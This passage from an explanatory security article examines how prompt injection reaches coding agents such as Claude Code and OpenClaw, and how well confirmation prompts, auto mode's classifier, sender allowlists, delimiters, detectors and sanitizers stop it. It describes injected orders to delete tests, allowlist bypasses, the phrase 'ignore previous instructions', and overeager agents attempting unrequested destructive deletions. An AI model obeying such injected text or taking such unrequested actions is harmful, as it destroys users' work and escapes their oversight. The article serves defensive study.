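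The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a job. Many of those rejections probably aren't about safety, since a developer may just want a different design, but they suggest that people read the plans. A plan arrives once, in ordinary prose, when the developer expects to make a decision, whereas permission prompts interrupt her dozens or hundreds of times a day, often with a shell command that takes some effort to understand.

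Dangerous commands are also rare, which makes it hard to stay alert. If one confirmation prompt in 10,000 were dangerous and a developer answered 100 a day, she would see a dangerous one about every 100 days. By then she would have approved thousands of harmless ones.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged for review by its safety systems and came only from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained an action scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

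This comparison draws on real work, but it is weaker evidence than the tester study. Users chose their own permission mode, and those who turned on auto mode while it was still optional may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either mode leads to serious harm in general.

### Approving a command from a phone

A developer who is away from her desk can still answer confirmation prompts if her channel supports permission relay, which forwards them to a chat app such as Telegram. When a prompt opens in the terminal, Claude Code also sends the channel server a request ID, the tool's name, a description of the action and a preview of its arguments. The server posts these to the chat, and the developer replies "yes" or "no" followed by the ID. Anthropic specifies that Claude Code accepts the first answer from either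 the chat or the terminal and applies it only to that tool call.

The request ID is five random lowercase letters. Claude Code never uses the letter "l", which looks like a 1 or a capital I on a phone, so there are 25⁵, or about 9.8 million, possible IDs. A stray "yes" in the chat approves nothing because it lacks the ID. If an ID comes up twice in one session, Claude Code ignores any phone reply that contains it, so an answer meant for one prompt cannot approve another.

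The ID identifies the prompt but not the person who replies. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through the channel can approve or deny tool use. Permission relay is therefore no check on an attacker who has taken over an account that the channel accepts, because the attacker can order the deletion and then approve it. It is a real check when the hostile text came in a crash report, because the text's author can't reply and the prompt goes to the developer.

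The value of asking a person also depends on what she can see. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.211 cut the preview to 200 characters, so the end of a long command could be missing, including the name of the folder it would delete. According to Anthropic, newer versions send up to 3,500 characters of each argument. For longer arguments, they keep the beginning and end and mark how much is missing from the middle. They also neutralize invisible characters and hide recognizable credentials, but never text that contains path characters or shell syntax.

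The channel server may still leave the preview out. In the example server in Anthropic's May documentation, the message to the phone contains only the tool's name and the description. For a shell command, the agent usually writes that description. An agent that has followed an injected instruction could say the command removes stale build files when it deletes other files, and the developer would approve it without seeing the command. Anyone who uses permission relay should check that the messages include the full command.

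Anthropic's study did not test approval by phone. The developer has less information on her phone than at her desk, where she can open the folder before answering, so there is little reason to expect her to do better than the testers.

Permission relay also has much less to do since auto mode became the default, because few prompts open.

### What auto mode's classifier receives

Anthropic calls the second model in auto mode the classifier. In the original design, it reviews an action in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs on only a few.

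The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project file with the developer's standing rules. According to Anthropic, it does not receive read-only lookups or the results of any tool call. Claude Code also withholds the agent's own explanations. (This describes reviews that Claude Code requests itself. In many current sessions, Anthropic's servers review the actions as part of the main model request, and the inputs may differ.)

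Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad idea. The agent might claim that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a folder certainly belongs to the current job. Without those arguments, the classifier has to judge the command itself.

Most hostile text enters the context through tool results, so withholding them from the classifier prevents an instruction in a web page or crash report from influencing it directly. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask for the secrets to be sent.

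In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly requested.

Withholding results may leave the classifier unable to trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent found in a query from one it made up. This probably matters more for deletion than for theft, because deleting a folder may be fine if a build created it ten minutes ago but disastrous if it holds last year's research. The classifier's input shows that the agent ran a build, but omits the output listing the files the build created.

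The classifier's default rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session is sensible, because an agent often needs to delete files it created but rarely needs to destroy older work without being asked.

### Whose words count as consent

A user can override the classifier's rule against destroying older files by explicitly asking for the deletion. Anthropic divides the classifier's rules into hard and soft denials. Nothing written in the session is supposed to override a hard denial, but the user's explicit request or an exception in the settings can override a soft one. The built-in rules on destructive actions are soft, and the only built-in hard denial covers sending data out.

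This is reasonable, because developers often want files deleted. But the request has to be specific. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorize it to overwrite the shared history on the server. An approval also normally covers only one action.

Because the user's words can lift the rule, it matters whether a channel message counts as the user's words. A Telegram message is neither typed by the user in the terminal nor returned by a tool call. Anthropic's auto mode documentation lists "user messages" among the classifier's inputs, and its channels documentation explains how messages reach the agent. Neither establishes whether the classifier receives channel messages or accepts them as consent.

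If the classifier accepts channel messages as consent, an attacker who gets a message into the channel could supply both the order to delete a folder and the consent that lifts the block. The protection would then depend on the agent refusing the order. If the classifier doesn't accept them, neither the attacker nor the developer can give consent through the channel. When the developer texts "delete the old build folder," the classifier would treat the deletion as unrequested and probably block it.

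Anthropic has dealt with similar questions in two other features. In one, an agent delegates part of a job to a subagent. The subagent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from a user, so everything in them looks authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the real user asked for.

The other feature lets one Claude Code session send messages to another. Anthropic states that such a message "never counts as your consent". Claude Code identifies the message to the receiving agent as coming from another session, and the message cannot be used to answer a confirmation prompt. The channel documentation has no equivalent rule. Channel messages might therefore count as consent, since people connect Telegram to give orders, but it would be unwise to assume either that they do or that they don't.

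The question is more serious for webhook alerts, which may quote a stranger.

A developer can remove most of the uncertainty by adding a hard denial rule against destroying files that existed before the session. She has to keep the "$defaults" entry in the list, or her rule will replace Anthropic's built-in rule against data theft. With this rule, no message should be able to authorize such a deletion, including her own. She would have to delete the files herself or switch to a mode that asks her for confirmation.

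### How often the classifier misses

Anthropic first tested the classifier on 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted during real work at the company. An employee had denied each action, or somebody had flagged it afterwards. These were mistakes by an overeager agent, with no attacker involved. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

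The first stage alone missed only 6.6%. So in about three-fifths of the cases that the two stages together missed, the first stage had flagged the action and the second had let it through. Anthropic accepts this because the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, compared with 0.4% for both stages together.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user might have said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. An injected deletion could get past the classifier in the same way if it arrived while the agent was working on a vague request to tidy up.

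Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, later tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions over two weeks and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether the repository was public and whether it had uncommitted work.

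Apollo repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen attacks matters more, because it shows that the classifier had not merely learned to recognize the examples Apollo shared.

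| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each | Person | 86.4% |
| The same commands | Auto mode | 11.0% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Auto mode, original version | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Auto mode, original version | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks | Auto mode, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |

The auto mode rates come from different sets of actions and different versions of the classifier, so they do not form a trend. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find failures. None of the tests gives a separate rate for injected deletions. The thefts were easier to catch than the overeager actions, which fits the idea that a deletion is harder to judge without knowing what the user wanted.

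A classifier miss causes harm only if the agent first requests the action. This is one reason these rates can be so much higher than the zero successes in 720 attempts that Trajectory Labs recorded for each Claude model in auto mode.

After a block, the agent may try another way to do the same thing, although Claude Code instructs it not to. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. With a 7% chance per attempt, it is 20%. The real chance is probably lower, because the same classifier evaluates much the same action against the same request each time.

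Anthropic limits these attempts. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and confirmation prompts return. If nobody answers, the action does not run. If the developer is there, she has to decide on the kind of action that the classifier has just blocked repeatedly. But she will have seen few prompts before this one, so approval fatigue should be less of a problem than it was for the testers.

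### The documented cases

If an agent had obeyed jqwik's order to delete tests, a reviewer might have stopped the deletion. The order was in the test output, which the classifier does not receive. The classifier would have received a request to run the tests and then a command to delete tests that existed before the session, which its default rules should block. A person in Manual mode would have faced the same mismatch between the request and the command, but the tester study suggests that many people would have approved the command anyway.

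The loss of 48,000 files in September would have been much harder for a person or a classifier to prevent. Clearing the test folder was part of the job, and the text of a deletion command does not show where a junction leads.

A careful reviewer could not have stopped the CurXecute attack, because the attacker's command ran before the developer could reject the edit. A confirmation prompt protects files only if the software waits for the answer before running the command.

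### Anthropic's case and Willison's objections

Anthropic compares auto mode with current practice, in which many developers approve permission prompts by reflex or turn them off. It gives an example from its own work. Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of GPUs during training. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

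Anthropic writes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command before approving it. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study. When auto mode first appeared in March, he raised the more basic objection that AI-based protections are "non-deterministic by nature". A model may allow a command it previously blocked, whereas an operating system that denies write access to a folder denies it every time. He would rather limit what an agent can reach, so that it cannot do much harm even when somebody fools it.

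*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that in a few runs of Johann Rehberger's August demonstration against auto mode, the classifier blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful program.

Willison's objection is strongest for deletions caused by a determined attacker. Blocking 89% of dangerous commands would prevent most accidents, but an attacker who can keep sending messages needs only one deletion to get through. Anthropic's advice overlaps with his. When it launched auto mode, it still recommended isolated environments because the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. If a developer runs auto mode inside a sandbox, a deletion that the classifier misses can destroy only the files that the sandbox allows the agent to change.

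## What does restricting who can message the agent prevent?

A sender allowlist, the list of accounts whose messages a channel passes on to the agent, stops strangers from giving the agent orders by chat. It does not stop hostile text that an approved account passes along or that the agent fetches with its own tools. It would not have stopped any of the four documented attacks, because none of them sent the agent a message through a channel.

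### A check before the model

The channel server checks the sender of each incoming message against the allowlist before it sends anything to Claude Code. Anthropic says the server silently drops messages from senders who are not on the list. Those messages never enter the context, so it makes no difference how persuasive they are or which model is running.

If a stranger sends 1,000 hostile messages from accounts that are not on the allowlist, none reaches the model. The allowlist is ordinary code and gives the same result every time, while role labels and safety training only change the odds that the model obeys a hostile message.

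The approved plugins for Telegram, Discord and iMessage include this check. Developers who write their own channel have to add it themselves.

### Pairing an account

The allowlist for Telegram or Discord contains account IDs, which most people don't know by heart. Pairing finds the right ID and confirms that the account's owner also controls the Claude Code session:

1. The developer starts Claude Code with the channel on and sends the bot any message.
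2. The bot replies in the chat with a code.
3. She enters the code in her Claude Code session to approve it.
4. The plugin adds the ID of the account that received the code to the allowlist.

A stranger who finds the bot can complete the first two steps but not the third. Anthropic tells users to switch the channel's policy to "allowlist" after pairing, so that only accounts already on the list can send messages. This also removes the risk that the developer later approves a stranger's code by mistake.

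OpenClaw also uses pairing by default, so the bot sends every unknown sender a code that the owner must approve. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* specifies that codes expire after an hour and that each channel can have at most three pending requests. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) lists code guessing as a threat but calculates about 500 billion possible codes (29⁸). Guessing a code would not help a stranger much anyway, because the bot already sends them one and the owner still has to approve it.

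The approval step therefore needs protection. Anthropic's *Claude-plugins-official access*, a set of instructions for managing the iMessage channel, tells Claude to refuse any approval request that arrives through a channel. It also tells Claude to require the code even when only one request is pending, because an attacker can create that request by texting the channel.

Anthropic describes this as a guarantee that incoming messages can never change who has access. But it depends on the model following written instructions, and the allowlist is an ordinary file that the channel server rereads. An agent that has followed an injected instruction from another source might be able to edit that file. The developer can prevent this by denying the agent write access to the file once she has finished pairing.

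### A group chat with five people

Anthropic tells developers to check the account that sent a group chat message, rather than the room it was sent to, because checking the room would let anyone in an approved group inject messages into the session.

Suppose the developer is in a Telegram group with four other people, and only she should control the agent. Messages from all five have the same room ID, but each person has a different sender ID.

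| Message | Check on the room | Check on the sender |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for a test run | Passes | Passes |
| A contractor writes "delete the old build folder" | Passes | Dropped |
| Somebody adds a sixth person, who writes the same thing | Passes | Dropped |
| The developer quotes the contractor's message and adds "can you look at this?" | Passes | Passes, and may include the contractor's words |

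The room check also lets a thief reach the agent through any member's account, including the least secure one. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gains access is 1% with the sender check and 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, with the room check and five members.

The last row is a problem for both checks. The developer is an approved sender, but she did not write all of the text.

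### Telegram, Discord, iMessage and a local webhook

The iMessage channel automatically accepts messages that the owner sends to herself, and she adds other people by phone number or email address. Anyone who can send messages from her Apple account therefore passes the check without pairing. Anthropic did not make pairing the default for iMessage because the channel reads her personal message database, so the agent would send a pairing code to every contact who texted her.

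A webhook has no chat account to check. Anthropic's basic webhook example accepts requests only from programs on the same machine. A longer version also requires a sender name in the request, but any program that knows the name can supply it. Anthropic says the name check is a stand-in for testing and that a real chat bridge would check the platform's user ID.

| Channel | How the owner approves a sender | Main weakness |
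|---|---|---|
| Telegram and Discord | Pairing, then locking the list | She may approve the wrong code |
| iMessage | Automatic for her own messages, by phone number or email address for others | Her Apple account is enough to get in |
| Local webhook, as in Anthropic's example | No approval beyond a sender name, and only in the longer version | Any program on the machine can send text |

Accepting messages only from the developer's machine becomes less useful when she wants alerts from a build service on the internet. She then needs a program to relay them, and every request it relays may appear to come from her machine.

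A signature is a better check. The service and the channel server share a secret key, and the service uses it to compute a short code from each message. The server repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code or alter a signed message unnoticed.

### OpenClaw's allowlist flaws

An allowlist works only if it identifies people by something others cannot copy, and in 2026 researchers repeatedly found that OpenClaw's allowlist did not. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, 119 of which concerned the part of the software that receives messages.

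In 13 of the 35 advisories examined closely, the allowlist could match a display name or username that people can change. Another ten involved webhooks that OpenClaw accepted without properly verifying the signature, often because it exempted requests that seemed to come from the same machine or a trusted relay. The remaining 12 involved leaked credentials or outside text that reached the agent.

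On Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, anyone could pass the check by changing their display name to match an entry on the list. Telegram usernames are unique, but someone else can claim one after its owner gives it up. OpenClaw fixed the Telegram flaw in February by accepting only numeric IDs, according to OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

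OpenClaw's developers had deliberately allowed usernames for convenience. Suwansathit and colleagues found an automated test that confirmed an approved username could trigger the agent. After the fix, the same test confirmed that it could not. The researchers attribute the repeated mistakes to OpenClaw's design, in which each of 15 chat connections had its own identity check. They argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13 bypasses.

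IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reported in June that the flaw had persisted in Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams after the Telegram connection was fixed. OSV database entries followed for Discord (*Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom*, 2026) and Slack (*OpenClaw*, 2026). Both rate the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity, and updates are available. The Telegram and Slack entries describe what an impostor could do but do not report any actual attacks.

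GitLab's *OpenClaw DM pairing-store identities could satisfy group allowlist authorization* (2026) describes a different flaw, which let people the owner had approved for direct messages also pass the allowlist check for groups. OpenClaw now keeps the two approvals separate.

Allowlists can still be a good defense despite these flaws. The fixes mostly removed code, and the chat platforms had always provided permanent IDs. Owners should use those IDs wherever OpenClaw offers a choice, including in its rules on which tools each group member can use, since those rules still accept display names.

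### Strangers in OpenClaw groups

According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, OpenClaw by default blocks group messages until the owner approves the group or its senders, depending on the platform, and then responds only when somebody mentions it. The owner can instead let every member of a group trigger the agent, which *Groups* describes as normal for a private room of trusted people. Approving a whole group rather than individual senders is harder to justify when the agent can run commands on the owner's computer.

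For direct messages, the owner can also choose an open policy, which requires an explicit wildcard in the allowlist. OpenClaw warns that under this policy, anyone who finds or guesses the bot's Telegram username can message it.

OpenClaw's allowlists control who can trigger the agent, but when an approved person triggers it, the model may by default also receive quoted messages, forwarded text and thread history from people who are not on the list. This context can include group messages that don't mention the agent.

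The `contextVisibility` setting can limit the background messages the agent sees to those from approved senders. A middle option also keeps any message that an approved sender explicitly quotes. This is convenient because people quote messages they want the agent to deal with, but it also gives a stranger's instructions an easy way to reach the agent. OpenClaw treats the default as a setting owners can tighten, not as a security flaw in itself.

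### Agents in Slack

Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, relies more on channel membership to control access than Claude Code's channels do. According to Anthropic, by default anyone in a Slack channel can give it work once an administrator or member has added it there. Administrators can restrict this to people in their Claude organization or, on the Enterprise plan, to people with certain roles.

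The agent's access also depends on the channel. Anthropic notes that everyone in a channel works with the same access, because the agent uses its own service accounts. Tenable, a security company, quotes Anthropic's warning that in a public channel "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". If an administrator gives the agent permission to delete database records in a public channel, anyone who can join the channel can ask it to delete them.

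Anthropic turns Claude Tag off by default in any channel that includes a Slack guest, such as a contractor. Administrators can let guests use it with reduced access, but a guest who clicks "approve" on a permission request does not grant it.

As with OpenClaw, people who can't give the agent orders can still contribute text. If a restricted member replies in a thread that an allowed member started, Claude receives the reply labeled as coming from someone who can't use Claude. It can use the reply as background but is not supposed to act on it. The restriction therefore depends partly on a hard check and partly on the model following the label.

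Slack says that mentioning Claude gives it access to the 20 most recent messages in a channel or the 50 most recent replies in a thread, so one request from an approved person could bring in dozens of messages from other people.

It is less clear whether the restriction stops automated posts. Anthropic says that its sign-in restriction covers only messages that people send personally, and that Claude can still reply to an app or bot that mentions it. Pluto Security, which tested Claude Tag in a live workspace, reports that Claude Tag ignored messages posted by programs. An administrator who connects an alert service should assume that its posts can make Claude start work.

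Pluto Security also tried to inject instructions through Slack messages, GitHub issues and project files, and Claude refused every time. The company cautions that its attempts were not exhaustive and that the refusals are the model's behavior, not a control the customer owns.

### Hostile text from an approved account

An approved person can pass on an attack without knowing it. If the developer forwards a customer's email that contains malicious instructions, the allowlist accepts the message because she sent it. Blocking forwarded text would remove some of this risk, but she may have connected the channel to forward messages like this.

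The allowlist also doesn't stop someone who has stolen an approved account, because it checks only the account and not the person using it. The thief can send orders and, if permission relay is on, approve them. Huang adds that OpenClaw stored login tokens and pairing credentials in unencrypted files, so anyone who could read them might take over the connected accounts.

The rule that access changes must come from the terminal is a disadvantage if the developer loses her phone on a train. It prevents a thief from adding more accounts by chat, but it also prevents her from removing her own account that way. She would have to reach her office computer or log the stolen phone out of Telegram from another device.

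An approved alert service can pass on a stranger's text in normal operation. In agentjacking, the planted text came through a genuine error tracker, and the agent fetched it with a tool, so no channel allowlist applied. Suwansathit and colleagues found related flaws in OpenClaw, which had copied text from Sentry log headers and Slack channel details into the model's context. Its design did not account for the possibility that someone could write instructions there.

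### Who sent it and who wrote it

Authenticating the sender establishes which account or service delivered a message, but not whether everything in the message is safe to act on. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) therefore distinguishes attackers who send messages through a channel from attackers who control the web pages, documents or emails that an agent retrieves.

The signature on a crash report can prove that the error tracker sent the report and that nobody changed it on the way. If a visitor typed an instruction into the web form that crashed, the signature covers that instruction too, but it proves only that the instruction came from the tracker unchanged.

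When the developer types a request into Telegram, she is both the sender and the author, so a message from her account is good evidence that the request is hers. An error tracker's reports, however, can include text written by visitors to her website. If she approves the tracker as a sender, she also lets in text from anyone who can cause an error on the site.

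## How far does cleaning the input help?

Cleaning a message is certain to remove an injected instruction only if it reduces the message to numbers and choices from a fixed list. Filters that allow ordinary sentences can stop most known attacks. But in a 2025 test where attackers adapted to the filters, attacks succeeded against the best filter 83% of the time.

Input sanitisation means removing, escaping, labelling, rewriting or rejecting parts of incoming text before the agent reads it. The output of jqwik, the test library that printed an instruction to delete tests, is a useful example for testing each method. It was plain text from a program the developer had chosen to run.

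### Control codes and invisible characters

Stripping the control codes that hid jqwik's instruction would leave it visible in the terminal, so the developer might notice it and remove the library. But the agent receives the same sentence with or without the codes, because it doesn't read the screen.

Unicode includes invisible characters. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether five OpenAI and Anthropic models would follow instructions written in them. Each test was a trivia question with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Without tools or any hint of hidden text, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With a tool for running code but no hint, the rate ranged from 0 to 11%. It reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations, but only when the system prompt revealed that the text contained a hidden instruction.

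A stranger who can only send messages can't change the system prompt, so the low figures apply. But coding agents have the tool, so the upper end of the 0 to 11% range is possible.

Graves recommends stripping the characters used to hide text, but warns that removing every zero-width character would break some emoji and Indic scripts. A filter can safely remove them all from an English build alert, but it needs to be narrower for a developer who writes to her agent in Hindi. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version and logging what the filter removed. The log is useful because crash reports have little reason to contain invisible characters, so a long run of them suggests an attack.

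Stripping therefore ensures, at best, that a person and the model read the same text. The text can still contain an order.

### A message that closes its own tag

Claude Code puts the text of a channel event between an opening and a closing tag. If a message could include its own closing tag, any text after that tag would appear to be outside the event, as if the developer or Claude Code had written it. Escaping prevents this by replacing the angle brackets in the message with codes that stand for them.

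The attributes in the opening tag need protection too. Anthropic allows only letters, digits and underscores in attribute names, and silently drops any field whose name contains another character. This stops a strange name from breaking the tag, but a build system that labels its run number "run-id" will lose that field. The rule doesn't cover attribute values or the body. In Anthropic's webhook example, the whole text of each request becomes the body of the event, so a developer who adapts the example should send herself a message with angle brackets and check how they reach the agent.

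Escaping works reliably for a program that reads the tag, because the program will find only one closing tag. A language model does not parse tags this way, and text that resembles a boundary can influence it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested injected instructions placed after an imitation of a finished reply. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, obeyed 95.0% of the instructions with the imitation and 71.4% without it. GPT-4o obeyed 11.5% with it and 14.1% without it. Removing the imitation would therefore have helped the small model somewhat, but the model would still have obeyed most of the instructions.

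The jqwik order contained no markup, so escaping would not have changed it.

### Limits on length and format

A length limit leaves an attacker less room for a persuasive story, but an instruction can be very short. The jqwik line was 68 characters long, and a limit low enough to exclude it would also cut most error messages.

Format checks can do more. Anthropic's example alert reports that a build failed on the main branch and gives a link, a severity and a run number. A channel server could require the severity to be one of three words, the run number to contain only digits, and the link to start with the build service's address. It could then discard the rest of the message and write its own sentence about the failed build, so a stranger would have no field in which to put an instruction.

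But the agent needs the cause of the build failure, so it will probably open the link to the log. The format check protects only the alert, not the log, which is free text and may quote a contributor's code or the output of a library like jqwik.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Cleaning was also an early defense against SQL injection, but programmers now have a better defense called the parameterized query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and supplies the text separately. If a visitor types a deletion command into a search for customer names, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds none.

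The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection in December 2025. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that a parameterized query works because a database handles instructions and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. A developer can leave a gap for data in a prompt, but the model receives the completed prompt as one sequence of tokens.

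David C describes detectors, special training and data labels as attempts to impose a distinction that the model lacks. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk with a language model. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

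Another difference is that a bug report is supposed to change what a coding agent does, while a customer's name never needs to change what a database does. The programmer therefore loses nothing by making that impossible in the database, but even a model with a perfectly separate input for data would still have to let the bug report influence which files it edits.

SQL injection became known in the 1990s and, according to David C, peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course.

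### Marking text as data

Developers can put delimiters around outside text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. This takes almost no effort and leaves the text intact. David C says it can make injection harder, but it does not guarantee protection.

Researchers have tested delimiters on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent 97 everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work and plants instructions in the tool results. Against one of its strongest attacks, Wang and colleagues found that delimiters lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate from 42.2% to 32.1%. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured a drop from 57.7% to 41.7%. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, combined four attacks on GPT-4.1 and found that delimiters lowered the rate only slightly, from 54.5% to 51.5%.

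The Microsoft researchers who proposed this technique, which they called "spotlighting", reported much better results than these, with the attack success rate falling from over 50% to under 2%. But they tried several ways of marking text, and the later tests used only delimiters, probably the weakest.

Repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better than delimiters. In Wang and colleagues' test, it cut the attack success rate from 42.2% to 21.8%, and the agent completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. A coding agent could do this too, although its user's request may be as vague as "fix the failing tests".

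The jqwik instruction would have reached the agent inside a tool result, which is already labeled. Delimiters would have added a second label without removing the instruction.

### Scanning with a detector

A detector is a program that classifies text as hostile or harmless. The simplest kind searches for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on this, because there are infinitely many ways to say the same thing.

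Trained detectors can have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, on injected instructions with and without an introduction of that kind. It reduced the success rate against GPT-4o from 38.6% to 0.1% when the introduction was present, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% when it was absent. jqwik's injected instruction began with such a phrase, so PromptGuard might well have caught it. It would have been much less likely to catch a plain request to delete the tests.

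False alarms are the other difficulty, because nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose a developer's channels and tools bring in 10,000 messages, of which 10 are hostile. If her detector catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag 9.5 hostile messages on average and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

In general, if h is the share of messages that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

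dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

When hostile messages are rare, a filter's false alarm rate affects the share of flagged messages that are hostile more than its detection rate does. If 1 in 1,000 messages is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 9% of the messages it flags are hostile. Raising detection to 100% would barely change that share, but cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

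Shi and colleagues measured both error rates for several detectors on AgentDojo. The table applies those rates to the same 10,000 messages. PromptArmor, their own tool, uses a general-purpose model to check whether a text contains an injection.

| Detector | Hostile messages caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
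| DeBERTa detector | 7.8 | 2,838 | 0.3% |
| DataSentinel | 5.1 | 10 | 34% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | Nearly 10 | 56 | 15% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | Nearly 10 | 7 | 59% |

The PromptArmor rows are impressive, but they cover only known attacks and the harmless text in one benchmark. Real build logs are full of commands and warnings, so they could easily cause more false alarms.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the software responds. If it stops the agent at every alarm, even a low false alarm rate interrupts many coding jobs, because each job involves so many tool results. With a 1% false alarm rate, a job with 50 harmless results has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) tested such a detector in *CommandSans*. No attack succeeded, but the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack fell from 69% to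 7%.

Sending the alarms to a person avoids those stoppages, but the reviewer would have to check about ten false alarms for every real one. Approval fatigue would probably set in, as it does with confirmation prompts.

### Claude Code's warning

In auto mode, Claude Code scans tool results with what Anthropic calls a prompt-injection probe, which runs on Anthropic's servers before the results enter the agent's context. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

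When the probe flags a tool result, it adds a warning but leaves the result in the context, so a false alarm does little harm. If the probe wrongly flags a test log, the agent still has the complete log and can continue with the job. But a real injection also stays in the context, and the agent has to heed the warning. If it doesn't, the action classifier, which never receives the tool result, can still block the deletion. Anthropic argues that getting past both checks is much harder than getting past either one alone. Its article on auto mode gives error rates for the classifier but not for the probe.

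Anthropic lists file reads, web pages, shell output and responses from outside tools among the text the probe scans. jqwik's output would count as shell output. Channel messages are not on the list, and they reach the agent without a tool call, so the probe may not scan crash reports that a developer forwards through a channel.

### Removing or rewriting the hostile part

A sanitizer tries to remove the injected instruction and pass on the rest of the input, so the agent can finish its task. Four designs from 2025 do this in different ways.

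PromptArmor asks a general-purpose model to copy out the injected passage. Ordinary software then finds the passage in the original text, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it.

CommandSans uses a much smaller model, with 279 million parameters, to flag tokens that are part of an instruction to an AI. Software then deletes the flagged tokens. Das and colleagues chose a model that can't follow instructions, so an attacker can't give it orders. The model doesn't flag instructions meant for people, so a request to mail an application form to an office stays in the text.

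DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that takes the user's request and the outside text and writes a clean copy of the text. They trained it on about 19,000 ordinary examples, with and without instructions inserted from other examples. Early versions sometimes made up an ending for the text or repeated it endlessly, so the team had to train the model not to. When a tool returns structured data, they filter each field separately and reassemble the structure, because rewriting it all at once could make it unreadable to other programs.

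Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tool-output firewall also rewrites each result in light of the user's request, but it uses a prompted general-purpose model instead of a specially trained one.

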